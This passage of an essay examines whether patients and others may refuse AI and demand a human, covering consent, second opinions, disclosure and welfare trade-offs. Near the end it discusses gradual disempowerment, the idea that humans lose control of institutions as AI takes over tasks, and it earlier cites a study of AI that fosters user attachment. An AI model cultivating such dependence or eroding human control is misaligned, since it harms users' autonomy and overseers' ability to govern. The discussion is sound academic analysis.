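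The 60% may not have been mistaken, because the people who rated the AI's replies had asked for them and may have been the ones most likely to find them comforting. Shi and colleagues found that emotional support from AI was better only when people had chosen it. If the widower would choose a person, high ratings from people who chose an AI are weak evidence that he would be happier with an AI.

### Why behaviour can mislead

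People may not choose what they say they prefer. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences reflect people's circumstances and the trade-offs they face. The patient may sincerely think that clinics should employ doctors to read scans, then choose the software because she can't bear to wait a week.

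People may also find it hard to put what they want into words. In the lottery experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, as few as two of a person's choices predicted later choices as well as her written instructions did. Choices were more informative largely because people had difficulty turning their preferences into instructions. Research on algorithms also suggests that behaviour is the better guide. In 2023 Himmelstein and Budescu found that people's stated preference for human advice does not predict whether they use it, and in 2024 Logg and Schlund found that people use algorithmic advice more consistently in real judgments than in hypothetical ones.

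People's choices can misrepresent their preferences when they have few options. The job seekers Wang and colleagues studied, for example, meant to apply to employers even when they thought those employers' use of AI was illegitimate. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, applicants accepted 92.1% of job offers after an AI interview and 93.6% after a human one. These similar rates may not mean that applicants approved of the AI. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month in a country where the minimum wage was $125 to $260, and few people would turn down such a job because they disliked the interviewer.

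An organisation can also change people's choices by making the human option worse. If a clinic cuts its doctors' hours until patients have to wait three months, more of them will choose the software, but that isn't evidence that they have stopped wanting to see a doctor.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people evaluate AI responses, recommends judging reports of preferences by their intended use. A clinic that wants to know how many patients will use its software next month should look at what patients do. If it wants to know whether patients think software ought to read scans, it has to ask them. To learn how much they value a doctor, it could offer the doctor and the software with the same wait, then lengthen the wait for the doctor and see when patients switch.

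### Who departs from the average

In the Philippines, applicants who chose the AI scored lower on the language test than those who chose a recruiter (3.14 out of 6, compared with 3.37). They may have expected to make a better impression on the AI. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* discusses what employers can infer from such choices. Even among survey respondents who thought AI would affect them badly at work, 65% chose the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected it to help them.

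Women's reactions seem to depend on what they expect from the AI. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. But Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a 2024 field study in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among top applicants, largely because women expected less prejudice from the AI.

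In Irlenbusch and colleagues' experiment, AI mainly put off people who generally avoid competition. Women in this group applied least often, although ChatGPT rated their applications highest of any group's. Many of them were underconfident, so telling them how well they were likely to do might have changed their decision.

### How experience changes the preference

Experience can correct a false belief about AI. In the games experiment, amateur designers first predicted that their own games would beat the AI's by 9 cents, and professionals predicted a lead of 17 cents. As soon as they read the AI's idea for a game, they predicted that the AI would win. Experience can also make people more averse to AI, as it did when participants studied by Dietvorst and colleagues saw an algorithm make mistakes.

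Experience with AI emotional support may change what people want as well as what they believe. Shi and colleagues found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human afterwards, even if they hadn't chosen the AI the first time. In the laboratory experiments they made the later choice immediately, so the effect might not last.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. A single conversation had no effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later, but repeated conversations over a month affected it. The effect was greatest when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking. The researchers warn that such systems may create demand for themselves.

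The game designers changed their predictions because they had learned something about the AI. If the widower came to prefer a chatbot that a company had designed to make him attached to it, his choice would partly reflect that design, and the company couldn't fairly cite that choice as proof that he had never needed a person.

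## Refusing AI in medicine

The patient with the shadow on her lung tells her clinic that she doesn't want software to read her scan. Even if her preference isn't based on a mistake, that doesn't settle what the clinic owes her. Medical ethics is a good place to look, because doctors already have to respect some decisions they think are bad.

### Consent and refusal

Before treating a patient, a doctor normally has to get informed consent, which means explaining the significant risks of the treatment and of the alternatives and getting the patient's agreement. The ethical basis of informed consent is autonomy, the idea that people should make decisions about their own bodies with the relevant information. Doctors may have an ethical duty to give patients information that the law doesn't require them to give.

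Consent would mean little if patients couldn't refuse. *Dealing with Racist Patients* (Paul-Emile, Smith and colleagues, 2016) describes a white man with heart failure who arrives at an emergency department and insults the black doctor who comes to treat him. He has no good reason to reject her, but if he is competent, she can't treat him against his will. Informed consent rules protect his refusal, as does the law of battery, which forbids touching people without permission. An adult Jehovah's Witness may likewise refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life.

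Competence is the ability to make a particular decision. Barned, Nwafor and Heesters (2025) explain in *Navigating discriminatory requests and refusals of healthcare workers* that it isn't a judgement about the whole person, so someone who can't manage her money may still be able to decide about an operation.

A patient can have a right to refuse treatment even when her preference is mistaken. If a clinic corrects her false belief about error rates and she still turns down a treatment because software recommended it, the clinic has to accept her decision. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which discusses British law, patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI.

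It is less clear that a patient can refuse to have software analyse her image, since the software doesn't touch her. The same work raises this doubt about slides of patients' tissue, because medical professionals have traditionally decided how to process samples and which tests to run. One patient quoted in *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a study of stroke care, wanted doctors to keep that freedom: "You don't ask the patient whether the doctor is allowed to use computers".

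Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view about large language models in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*. They think patients have strong claims over their bodies, their health information and decisions that directly affect their care, but less clearly established claims over the tools a doctor uses to think. On this view, the patient's objection is stronger if the clinic would send her scan to an outside company. If her data stays in the clinic and a doctor makes the final decision, she needs another reason to object.

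### Refusing software and getting a doctor

In lecture slides, the bioethicist Holm (2024) lists refusing AI and receiving "human only" care as a single right, but Temsah and colleagues separate them. A patient makes a negative claim when she asks the clinic to leave the software off, and a positive claim when she asks it to provide a doctor, which takes staff, time and money. The positive claim is also incomplete until somebody specifies how good the doctor has to be, how soon the doctor must read the scan and who will pay, because a chest specialist tomorrow and a trainee in six weeks would both count as human care.

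The right to refuse doesn't include a right to whatever alternative the patient prefers. For example, someone who turns down the surgeon on duty doesn't gain a right to the best surgeon in the country.

But a right to refuse may be worth very little without an alternative. If no doctor is free to read the scan, the patient can avoid the software only by leaving the shadow unexplained. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists. A clinic that offers no such alternative can't cite the patient's right to refuse as proof that she had a real choice, though it isn't obliged to provide one at any cost.

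AusDoc's *Patients should have the right to refuse AI scribes ‘without retaliation’* describes a privacy group's complaint about AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and write the notes. The group cited a report that a Melbourne psychiatrist had told patients to find another doctor if they wouldn't consent to a scribe. The psychiatrist could easily write the notes instead. A patient who refused might face a long wait for another doctor and have to tell a painful story again, so some might consent only to avoid that. Making care conditional on accepting AI is harder to justify when a human alternative is easy to provide.

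### Three grounds for a right to refuse

In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) return to a right they had proposed in 2020 on three grounds. It would let patients withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning and insist that physicians do both, though patients couldn't avoid AI equipment altogether.

One reason to want a doctor is that doctors help patients form preferences and act on them. Suppose a patient can have a biopsy now or wait three months for another scan. She may not know which she prefers until a doctor asks whether she is more afraid of the needle or of the waiting. If software only recommends a biopsy, she never has that conversation. This is a good reason to involve a doctor in planning her treatment, but the doctor could have the same conversation after software has read the scan.

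Another ground is that AI systems can be biased and opaque. Ploug and Holm cite an algorithm that helped to select patients for extra care. Removing its racial bias would have raised the share of black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. A patient can't detect such a bias from her own case, and her doctor may not be able to explain how the software reached its answer. But doctors can be biased too, so this ground is strongest against a particular system that hasn't been properly tested on patients like her.

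Ploug and Holm's remaining ground for a right to refuse AI is that patients can have rational concerns about how it will change society. A patient might accept that the software is excellent and still worry that doctors will lose the skill to read scans. Ploug and Holm call the right to act on such worries a political right. They say the worries must meet conditions of rationality and public reason, which roughly means that fellow citizens could take them seriously whatever their own religion or philosophy.

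This reason for refusing AI doesn't depend on the software being worse, so better AI can't remove it. But one refusal will hardly affect the future of medicine, and people can't usually opt out of a public policy because they have reasonable doubts about it. For example, someone who objects to a new motorway still has to help pay for it. Ploug and Holm could answer that the clinic is asking the patient to take part in AI medicine, not just to pay for it.

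### Whether the reasons have to be good

A critic replied in the same journal, also in 2020, agreeing that patients should have the right to refuse but disputing that it could depend on whether their interest in refusing was rational. If it did, somebody would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. A hospital might accept a fear of doctors losing their skills as rational but reject a religious belief that only a person may judge the sick. Hospitals don't apply such a test to Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions.

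Ploug and Holm's 2023 description protects people's concerns "in so far as" they are rational, which suggests that an irrational concern wouldn't count. This seems to conflict with a defence they might offer, that they never meant hospitals to question each patient. On that defence, rational concerns could justify giving everyone the right, just as the value of serious political argument helps to justify letting people talk nonsense.

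The critic bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism, the fact that people in one society live by different values. This basis fits the law of consent better. It also protects a whim as much as a deep conviction, so the right needs limits that don't depend on the patient's reasons. The critic proposes three: the right shouldn't make a physician cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, it shouldn't cost too much, and it shouldn't deprive other patients of adequate care.

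These limits mostly restrict what the patient can demand. She doesn't have to justify refusing the software, and if she will accept having no reading, she takes nothing from other patients. If she wants a specialist to spend half an hour on her scan instead, she may have to explain why, because the clinic has to compare her need for that time with other patients' needs.

### A second opinion from another machine

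By 2023 Ploug and Holm had come to see refusal as poor protection against bad AI. A patient who refuses avoids the software's mistakes but doesn't correct them, and she loses whatever the software does well. As AI improves, she will also be under more pressure to give up her right, and may click "I agree" out of habit. They argue for a further right:

1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
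2. AI diagnosis will inevitably harm some people through errors and bias.
3. A second opinion protects them better than consent or refusal does.
4. There is no compelling reason against providing one.
5. So patients should have a right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis.

The right to a second opinion is a positive right, so the health service would have to arrange one. Ploug and Holm think another AI system could provide it instead of a physician, perhaps at a reasonable price.

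They limit the right of refusal to AI partly because a system that is no longer being updated gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data. Asking it to reconsider is therefore pointless, whereas a doctor can look again and change her mind. Some newer AI systems do vary their answers, but a second answer from the same system is still not an independent opinion. Doctors may also be poor checks on AI, since they tend to defer to software and can lose their skills as they come to rely on it.

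The second system has to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose both miss 6% of tumours. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same tumour in only 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of cases. If they learned from the same scans and fail on the same tumours, the figure stays at 6%, and the second system finds none of the tumours the first missed. More opinions can also mean more false alarms. If each system wrongly sees a tumour in 10% of healthy people, and their errors are unrelated, at least one will do so in 19% (1 − 0.9²). Ploug and Holm acknowledge that researchers still need to work out what makes one AI system independent enough of another.

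A second AI helps the patient if she is worried about accuracy, but not if she wants a person to be responsible for the diagnosis. Ploug and Holm suggest that letting patients choose between an AI and a physician could balance accuracy, explanation and trust. They add that future evidence may favour offering only the AI, which would suit a service whose only aim is to catch mistakes.

They also defend a patient's right to choose a decision by AI alone if it is likely to turn out better than one with human participation, even if no doctor can explain the result. On this view, a hospital that insisted on a doctor's judgement would wrong a patient who wanted the more accurate AI.

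In 2025 Ploug, Holm and three colleagues proposed a set of patient rights in *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, a paper in the Royal Society of Medicine's journal. Under their proposal, patients could ask for an explanation, give or withdraw consent, and seek a second opinion. They could also refuse diagnosis or screening that used publicly available data without their consent, which might stop a health service from searching people's social media posts for signs of depression.

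*Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* notes that the EU's AI Act mainly creates obligations for others rather than new rights for patients. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* finds that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right not to be subject to automated medical decisions.

Rights of this kind leave sick people to protect themselves. According to Bar-Ilan University, a forthcoming article on the duty to care argues that AI regulation tends to assume an autonomous patient who exercises rights, although many patients are anxious, confused or dependent on their doctors. Someone waiting to hear whether she has cancer is unlikely to ask how independent two AI systems are of each other. Ploug and Holm agree that regulators still have to keep bad systems out of hospitals, but they claim that regulation protects populations and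 can't deal with every risk to a particular patient.

### When AI is part of every visit

A patient who says "no AI" may be refusing more than she realises. A doctor can turn off an AI scribe that takes notes for one appointment, and a radiologist can read one scan without AI. *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* (Ruppelt, Anthony and Farmer, 2026) reports that nearly a third of physician practices use scribes and that patients can opt out of them. But some hospitals' electronic records include AI that warns staff when a patient is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* reports that neither patients nor clinicians can typically opt out of those warnings.

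When a patient refuses AI, the clinic should find out what she objects to. Temsah and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask about the concern behind the refusal, explain what the AI does, work out which uses they can avoid, and record what they and the patient agree. If she is afraid that a company will keep her data, hiding an AI's sepsis warning from her nurse won't help her. If she wants a doctor to take responsibility for her diagnosis, she may not mind the warning.

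A patient who refuses AI may have to accept worse care. If a doctor working without the software would be slower or miss more, the clinic should tell her so and let her decide, provided it can spare the doctor and the care is still safe. If the clinic can't remove the AI, it should tell her that too. If it accepted her refusal anyway, she would wrongly believe that her care didn't involve AI.

Some people argue that patients implicitly consent to whatever is standard medical practice. That is reasonable for a machine that counts blood cells, which few patients would be surprised to hear about, but the argument is weaker for AI. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* cites a study in which about 65% of US hospitals used AI-assisted predictive models, but fewer than half of those hospitals checked the models for bias. A practice can be common before anyone has shown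 that it is good, and patients can't implicitly consent to something they don't know is happening.

The human alternative may also get worse over time. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, asked what would happen if AI reporting of scans became normal and humans lost the skill or weren't available. A radiologist who reads thousands of scans a year might read only a few dozen once software takes over, so patients who used their right to refuse AI would get a doctor who was out of practice.

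*Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* describes a focus group participant who imagined deciding for someone who couldn't decide for themselves. The participant would reject AI that only saved time, but would feel "kind of forced to" accept it if it could do something people couldn't. This pressure doesn't wrong anyone, since no clinic can make doctors better than they are. But a health service is partly responsible for that pressure if it lets its doctors' skills decline and then tells patients that the software is their only good option.

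### Requests for a particular clinician

Hospitals have long dealt with patients who care who treats them, and many let patients choose their doctor's sex. A Muslim woman who asks for a female doctor, for example, will often get one. The American Medical Association's ethics council considers it appropriate to respect such requests when clinically feasible (*Amendment to E-1.2.2, “Disruptive Behavior by Patients”*, 2019). The council also accepts that some patients reasonably expect a doctor of their own ethnicity to understand them better. Paul-Emile and colleagues add the case of a traumatised veteran who refuses a clinician of the same ethnic background as soldiers he once fought.

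The man who insulted the black doctor has no such reason. The council recommends that physicians generally decline requests based solely on prejudice. Paul-Emile and colleagues think that hospitals shouldn't accommodate a patient in stable condition who persists with a bigoted request, though they may help him transfer elsewhere. The hospital respects the man's refusal of the black doctor whatever his reasons, but it doesn't have to find him a white one. It considers his reasons before deciding whether to grant that request.

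Hospitals decline these requests largely to protect their staff. The council cites a 2017 survey in which 59% of respondents had heard an offensive remark from a patient about a physician's personal characteristics. US law also protects employees from discrimination, and nurses have successfully sued employers who made them give way to patients' racial demands. None of this applies to software, which has no employment rights and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings to hurt. A hospital therefore has less reason to turn down a request for a human than a request for a white doctor. (If a patient asks for the software to avoid a black radiologist, the request insults a person, and the hospital should treat it as it would any other racist request.)

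A physician who has no reason to decline a request may still lack a reason to agree to it. The council advises physicians to consider a request for another doctor when it stems from a bad personal experience, agreeing would make care more effective, and another qualified physician is available. A woman whose benefits stopped because of a computer error might meet the first two conditions if she asked for a human to assess her, but the clinic would still need to have someone available.

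Refusing a trainee is closer to refusing AI, because patients who do so are often worried about competence and responsibility rather than the clinician's race or sex. Barned and colleagues revised the guideline that a large Toronto hospital network uses for requests about staff. Managers first consider how urgent the case is, whether the patient can make decisions, whether the patient has religious, cultural or trauma-related needs, and whether the clinician is a trainee. They then ask whether the request is discriminatory, who is making it, and what the clinician wants to do. A teaching hospital has to train doctors for future patients, and refusals make that harder. But a patient who is able to decide may wait for a fully licensed clinician, although this could delay treatment.

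Applied to AI, that rule would let patients choose a doctor, but they might have to wait for one. The compromise is appealing, but it depends on the hospital having licensed doctors anyway, and a hospital might one day have to employ radiologists solely for people who refuse software. Also, a patient who refuses a trainee normally gets a more skilled doctor, whereas one who refuses AI may wait longer for a less accurate reading.

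### Telling patients about AI

Patients can refuse AI only if they know the clinic uses it. Kondrup (2025), in *AI in Medicine*, warns that patients are often unaware of AI in their care and that consent could become a mere checkbox. The Mayo Clinic records some conversations between nurses and patients for AI to process unless patients opt out, but 404 Media's *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits* reports that some patients probably don't know this is happening, which would leave them unable to opt out.

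Clinics may worry that telling patients about the use of AI will make them unhappy. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested this with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. In late 2023, participants read imaginary patient messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan, along with replies to them. Physicians wrote some of the replies. GPT-3.5, an AI model, wrote others, which physicians checked and barely changed. The researchers randomly labelled each reply as human or AI, or left it unlabelled, regardless of who wrote it.

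On a five-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher for replies written by the AI than for those written by humans, and felt 0.43 points more cared for. But labelling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. The label's effect didn't detectably depend on who had written the reply or how serious the topic was. An honestly labelled AI reply should therefore satisfy people slightly more than an honestly labelled human one, by about 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17 points. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, so some of the difference may be due to busy doctors writing short answers.

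Replies without a label scored about the same as replies labelled human. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people may assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise. If so, a clinic that doesn't label its AI-written replies leaves patients with a false belief about who wrote them.

The researchers conclude that health systems should disclose AI, since the loss of satisfaction is small and patients have a right to information relevant to their care. The second reason is better. If patients had been furious to learn that an AI wrote the message, that would have shown how much they cared about who wrote it, and the clinic would have had even less excuse for hiding it. The study measured satisfaction with hypothetical messages among mostly well-educated volunteers, and didn't measure whether they would have refused the AI.

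The wording of a disclosure matters as well. When 893 participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI, the most popular, ranked first by 33%, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated ...". Duke is adopting it. This wording is misleading if an AI drafted the message and Dr. T. only approved it, because a patient who objects to AI drafts might think the doctor had used a spellchecker. "An AI drafted this message and Dr. T. checked it" would probably be less popular, but it would give the patient the information she needs to refuse.

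Clinics can't mention every piece of software, so they need a way to decide what to disclose. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) examines an argument for disclosure based on patients' right to decide about risks. But if software misses fewer tumours than a clinic's doctors, a clinic that disclosed only extra risks would have to warn patients about relying on its doctors. It makes more sense to disclose AI when it substantially affects a diagnosis or treatment, when it sends data elsewhere, or when patients would otherwise think they were dealing with a person. Cavalier and colleagues mention letting each patient choose how much to hear about AI, though they think this would be hard in practice.

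Telling patients about AI doesn't make them responsible for how well it works. One participant in the pilot survey feared that clinicians would use consent to shift responsibility for AI onto patients. If the software misses a patient's tumour because the clinic never tested it with its own scanner, the clinic is at fault, even if she signed a form agreeing to its use.

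## Weighing the preference against errors and other people's claims

A patient can refuse the software, but her clinic still has to decide whether to employ doctors for the people who refuse it. A doctor reading her scan can't see anyone else in that time. If doctors miss more tumours than the software, some of the people who ask for a doctor will be worse off. The clinic has to weigh these losses against how much having a doctor matters to the patients who want one.

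### A rule for one patient

The comparison involves four quantities:

- v, the value of the human process to the person who wants it
- d, the extra error rate it brings
- h, the harm that an average error does
- c, the cost to other people

On welfare grounds alone, the human process is worth providing when

v > d × h + c.

All the terms have to be in the same unit. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, or "healthy year" for short, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less than 1.

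In an invented example, a clinic's doctors are wrong in 15% of cases and its software in 10%, and a patient loses half a year of healthy life with each error. The expected loss from choosing a doctor is then 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 healthy years, or about nine days. If the choice leaves nobody else worse off, the clinic should provide a doctor for any patient who values having one at more than nine days of healthy life.

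If 1,000 patients ask for a doctor, the clinic can expect 50 extra errors and a loss of 25 healthy years. Suppose the clinic then tells them the error rates, and 600 change their minds. The other 400 can expect 20 extra errors and a loss of 10 healthy years. The break-even value for each of them is still nine days, but the clinic no longer accepts extra errors for people who wanted a doctor only because they thought doctors were more accurate.

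Each reading also takes 20 minutes of a doctor's time, or 333 hours for 1,000 patients and 133 for 400. If the doctors would otherwise be idle, c is close to zero. If an hour of their time would give other patients 0.03 healthy years (also an invented figure), each reading deprives those patients of 0.01 healthy years, and the break-even value rises to 0.035 healthy years, or almost 13 days.

The value v should be what a doctor is worth to a patient once she knows the error rates. If she says a doctor is worth a month to her because she thinks doctors miss less, her v includes accuracy, which the clinic has already counted in d. The rule also works when the doctors are more accurate. In that case d is negative, and the clinic has a reason to provide a doctor even for patients who have no preference.

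### Measuring what a doctor is worth

Of the four quantities, v is the hardest to measure. One method is to ask how long people would wait. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, did this with 802 Australians eligible for screening. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary programmes that differed in the AI's role, accuracy and owner, and in how soon results came, among other things. The baseline was two specialists who could both see the AI's results. Participants would accept AI in place of one specialist if results came 10 days sooner, and AI alone if they came 39 days sooner. Australian screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, already delivers results in about two weeks, so on average no gain in speed would have been enough to make participants accept AI alone.

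The 39-day average describes hardly any of the participants. Pearce and colleagues sorted them into three groups by how they chose. For 40%, accuracy mattered most, and their dislike of AI alone was worth only about two days of waiting, a result that could be due to chance. For another 42%, that dislike was worth about 106 days. The remaining 18% objected most to a foreign company owning the AI. A screening service that used 39 days for everyone would overstate v for the first group and understate it for the second.

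A day of waiting is also not the same as a day of healthy life. Thirty-nine days of waiting would equal the nine healthy days in the invented example only if each day of waiting were nearly a quarter worse than an ordinary day. That is believable for someone who has been told she has a shadow on her lung, but less so for someone awaiting a routine result.

Some people might also stay away if they can't have a human. Pearce and colleagues predicted that replacing one of the two specialists with AI would reduce attendance by 5.3% among women who had been screened before. Such absences could cancel the invented clinic's whole gain in accuracy. If each absence did as much harm as an error, about 56 absences per 1,000 people would be enough. For screening, the number would be much higher, because most women who skip it have no cancer to miss. The predicted drop also relies on what participants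 said they would do in a survey, where refusing has no consequences.

Another method is to ask what people would pay. Aviles-Blanco (2021), in *Economic evaluation of process utility*, analysed interviews that asked 1,514 people in Spain to imagine needing treatment for a blocked heart artery. They could have a procedure to insert a small tube or take pills that worked equally well. Of these people, 92.5% preferred the pills, and they would pay €5,693 on average to avoid the procedure. But Aviles-Blanco calculated that a health service that pays up to €40,000 for a year of healthy life should spend only €224 on the pills, because avoiding the procedure adds so little to measured health.

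At €40,000 per healthy year, €5,693 is worth 52 days of healthy life and €224 is worth two. If patients at the invented clinic cared as much about having a doctor as these people did about avoiding the procedure, the clinic should provide doctors only if the larger figure is used. Anyone who reports a single figure for v should therefore say how they got it.

Part of the discrepancy arises because standard health questionnaires cover things like pain, mood and physical functioning, but not how a consultation went. Brennan, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating process utility into cost-effectiveness analysis*, tried to correct this in an English trial involving women with pelvic floor problems. One group filled in an online questionnaire and then spoke to a clinician by telephone, while the other had the usual face-to-face appointment. The telephone group rated the communication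 more highly, but on the standard measure they were about a day of healthy life worse off. Adding a question about communication to the measure put them about a day better off instead, and raised the chance that the telephone service was good value from 35% to about 60%. Only 53 patients had complete data, so the study is better evidence that the measure can be corrected this way than that telephone appointments are better.

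Economists can also estimate procedural utility without asking anyone to put a price on it. Frey and colleagues describe a study of more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland, where some cantons let citizens vote directly on many more issues than others do. Foreigners live under the same local laws but can't vote. People were more satisfied with their lives in cantons with more voting rights, and the effect was about three times as large for citizens as for foreigners. The foreigners' gain roughly measures the value of better government, and the extra gain among citizens roughly measures the value of taking part. Citizens and foreigners differ in other ways, though the researchers adjusted for income and employment. The method suits courts and public services better than a single scan, which is too small a part of most people's lives to affect their overall satisfaction.

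Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 choice experiments on AI in health care. Participants gave the most weight to effectiveness in 17 of the 30 AI uses covered. This suggests that many people would themselves put d × h ahead of v, although the ranking depends on how bad the worst AI on offer was.

### Why money is an unfair measure

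A lawyer might offer £500 to have a doctor read her scan, and a cleaner £20. The cleaner may want a doctor just as much but have less to spend. If a clinic takes these offers as measures of v, it will conclude that rich people's wishes matter more.

People also dislike price as a way of sharing out scarce things. Frey and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. In another survey about a shortage, 73% thought a price rise unfair, but only 24% said the same of first come, first served. If doctors' time is scarce, patients may well think it fairer to allocate it by queue than by price.

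Waiting is also a biased measure of how much people want a human. A retired man can wait an afternoon and lose little, while a woman paid by the hour loses wages. If the shadow is a tumour, the patient who waits longest to show how much she wants a doctor may also harm herself the most.

A clinic might instead offer patients money to accept the software. Frey and colleagues report that villagers' support for an unwanted facility nearby fell when researchers offered them compensation for accepting it. Such offers can look like bribes. Help that addressed the villagers' worries, such as better medical facilities for those afraid of health risks, had a better chance of success. Similarly, a patient who wants somebody to answer for her diagnosis may be insulted by an offer of £50 but satisfied if she is given the name of a doctor she can ring.

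### Who bears the loss

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. If the patient knows the error rates and a doctor is available, she bears the extra risk herself. Her autonomy may then be reason enough to let her see one, and the clinic doesn't need to check that a doctor is worth nine days to her. People accept larger risks to go skiing, and nobody asks them to show that the pleasure outweighs the expected injury.

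The weighing changes when the patient is six years old and her parents are the ones who want a doctor instead of software. Most of the value of having a doctor (v) then goes to the parents, while the child bears the errors. The child may be calmer with a doctor she knows, and the clinic should count that. But the parents' own discomfort with software is a poor reason to accept a higher chance of missing her illness.

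In criminal justice, the losses fall on more people. A defendant may want a human judge to decide on his bail. But satisfying that preference harms victims who had no say in it if human judges more often release people who go on to commit violent crimes than AI systems would, and it harms other defendants if human judges more often jail people who would have done no harm. His preference alone can't justify either loss. If he is entitled to a human judge, it must be because of what the state owes someone it may lock up, and that obligation doesn't depend on how much he wants one.

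The next patient in the queue can object that the doctor was busy. If this patient is sicker than the person who asked for a doctor, 20 minutes may matter far more to her than c indicates, because c is an average over everyone who might have used the time.

An accurate total can still mislead because it doesn't show who bears the losses. If having a doctor is worth ten healthy days to each of 1,000 patients, they gain about 27 healthy years in total, slightly more than the 25 they lose through errors, so the rule favors providing doctors. If the same errors instead fell on 50 strangers, each would lose half a year so that the 1,000 could have a more comfortable appointment. The total would be the same, but the strangers would have a much stronger complaint than patients who accepted the risk for themselves. A public body should therefore require more than a narrow surplus before it acts on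 a preference that harms other people.

### When most people switch

So far c has been fixed, but it depends on how many other people want a human. Suppose a clinic pays a radiologist £100,000 a year (an invented figure) to read scans for patients who refuse software. She costs £20 per patient if there are 5,000 of them, but £1,000 per patient if there are only 100. Everyone who switches to the software makes the human service more expensive for those who remain, and the clinic may close it while some patients still badly want it.

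Or the clinic may start to charge for human involvement. *Using Theory-Based Frameworks to Identify Barriers, Facilitators, Expectations, and Willingness to Pay*, a study of online medical consultations in China, found that many participants expected fully automated services to be free or cheap and were more willing to pay when a health professional reviewed the advice. *Preferences for digital health services among patients with chronic kidney disease* found that patients valued adding a kidney specialist to a nurse-led service at about 53 yuan and adding AI features at about 31 yuan. These amounts come from hypothetical choices, but together the studies would give a company good reason to charge extra for human involvement.

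Whether that would be unjust depends on what the human provides. If the software reads scans better, a poor patient who gets only software has the more accurate reading, and the rich patient has paid for company. That difference is hardly a serious injustice. It would be much worse if a rich builder could pay for a hearing before someone with the power to change the award while a poor builder had to accept the software's decision. The two would then have unequal standing before the law, and a state that allowed this would have to explain why one deserved a hearing more than the other.

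Patients who choose doctors can also benefit other people by keeping radiologists in practice, which is useful if the software fails or needs checking. In the rule, this lowers c and could even make it negative. But a hospital could keep its radiologists skilled without putting any patient at extra risk, for instance by having them read a sample of old scans whose results it already knows.

### Whether institutions need people in them

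A larger worry is gradual disempowerment, the argument that people could end up with little influence over the institutions that govern them if AI takes over one task after another. Institutions serve people partly because people run them. Officials can object to a cruel policy, leak it or refuse to carry it out, and governments depend on citizens' work and taxes. Handing this work to AI could weaken these checks even if each handover is sensible by itself and no AI system rebels.

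Welfare offices are a small-scale example of how this could happen. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) points out that a frontline official can soften a rule for one claimant, but once the rule is in software, somebody has to redesign the system to soften it. An official who sees that a woman missed her deadline because she was in hospital can excuse it. The same freedom lets another official be lenient only with people he likes, so this responsiveness can make decisions less fair. Adding a human reviewer to the software may not restore the responsiveness, because the reviewer may lend legitimacy to the software's output instead of correcting it.

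*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the process might feed on itself:

1. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive.
2. So they delegate more decisions to AI.
3. People who no longer make these decisions lose the ability to make them.
4. They then can't challenge the AI's decisions, and the arrangement becomes permanent.

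This is a theory about the future, and any of its steps could fail. Institutions could pay for slower human deliberation where they value it, as courts already do with juries. People can also contest a decision they couldn't make themselves, as litigants do when they hire a lawyer.

Critics' more basic objection is that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners still have power, and the danger is that a few people will have too much of it. They also doubt that anyone would give up power without noticing. Defenders of the argument point to the British monarch, in whose name the government does many things he doesn't decide. The critics answer that kings lost their power through wars, revolutions and the fear of more of them, so they did not lose it without noticing. Defenders reply that competition can push people to hand over power they would rather keep, since a company or country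 that relies on slower human decision-makers may fall behind.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects the argument to how people use AI now. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but produce work that departs from what the people value, more and more of the important work could depart from human values. However, the paper also says that deferring to an AI isn't in itself disempowering. For example, a patient who lets software read her scan because it misses fewer tumours is getting what she wants.

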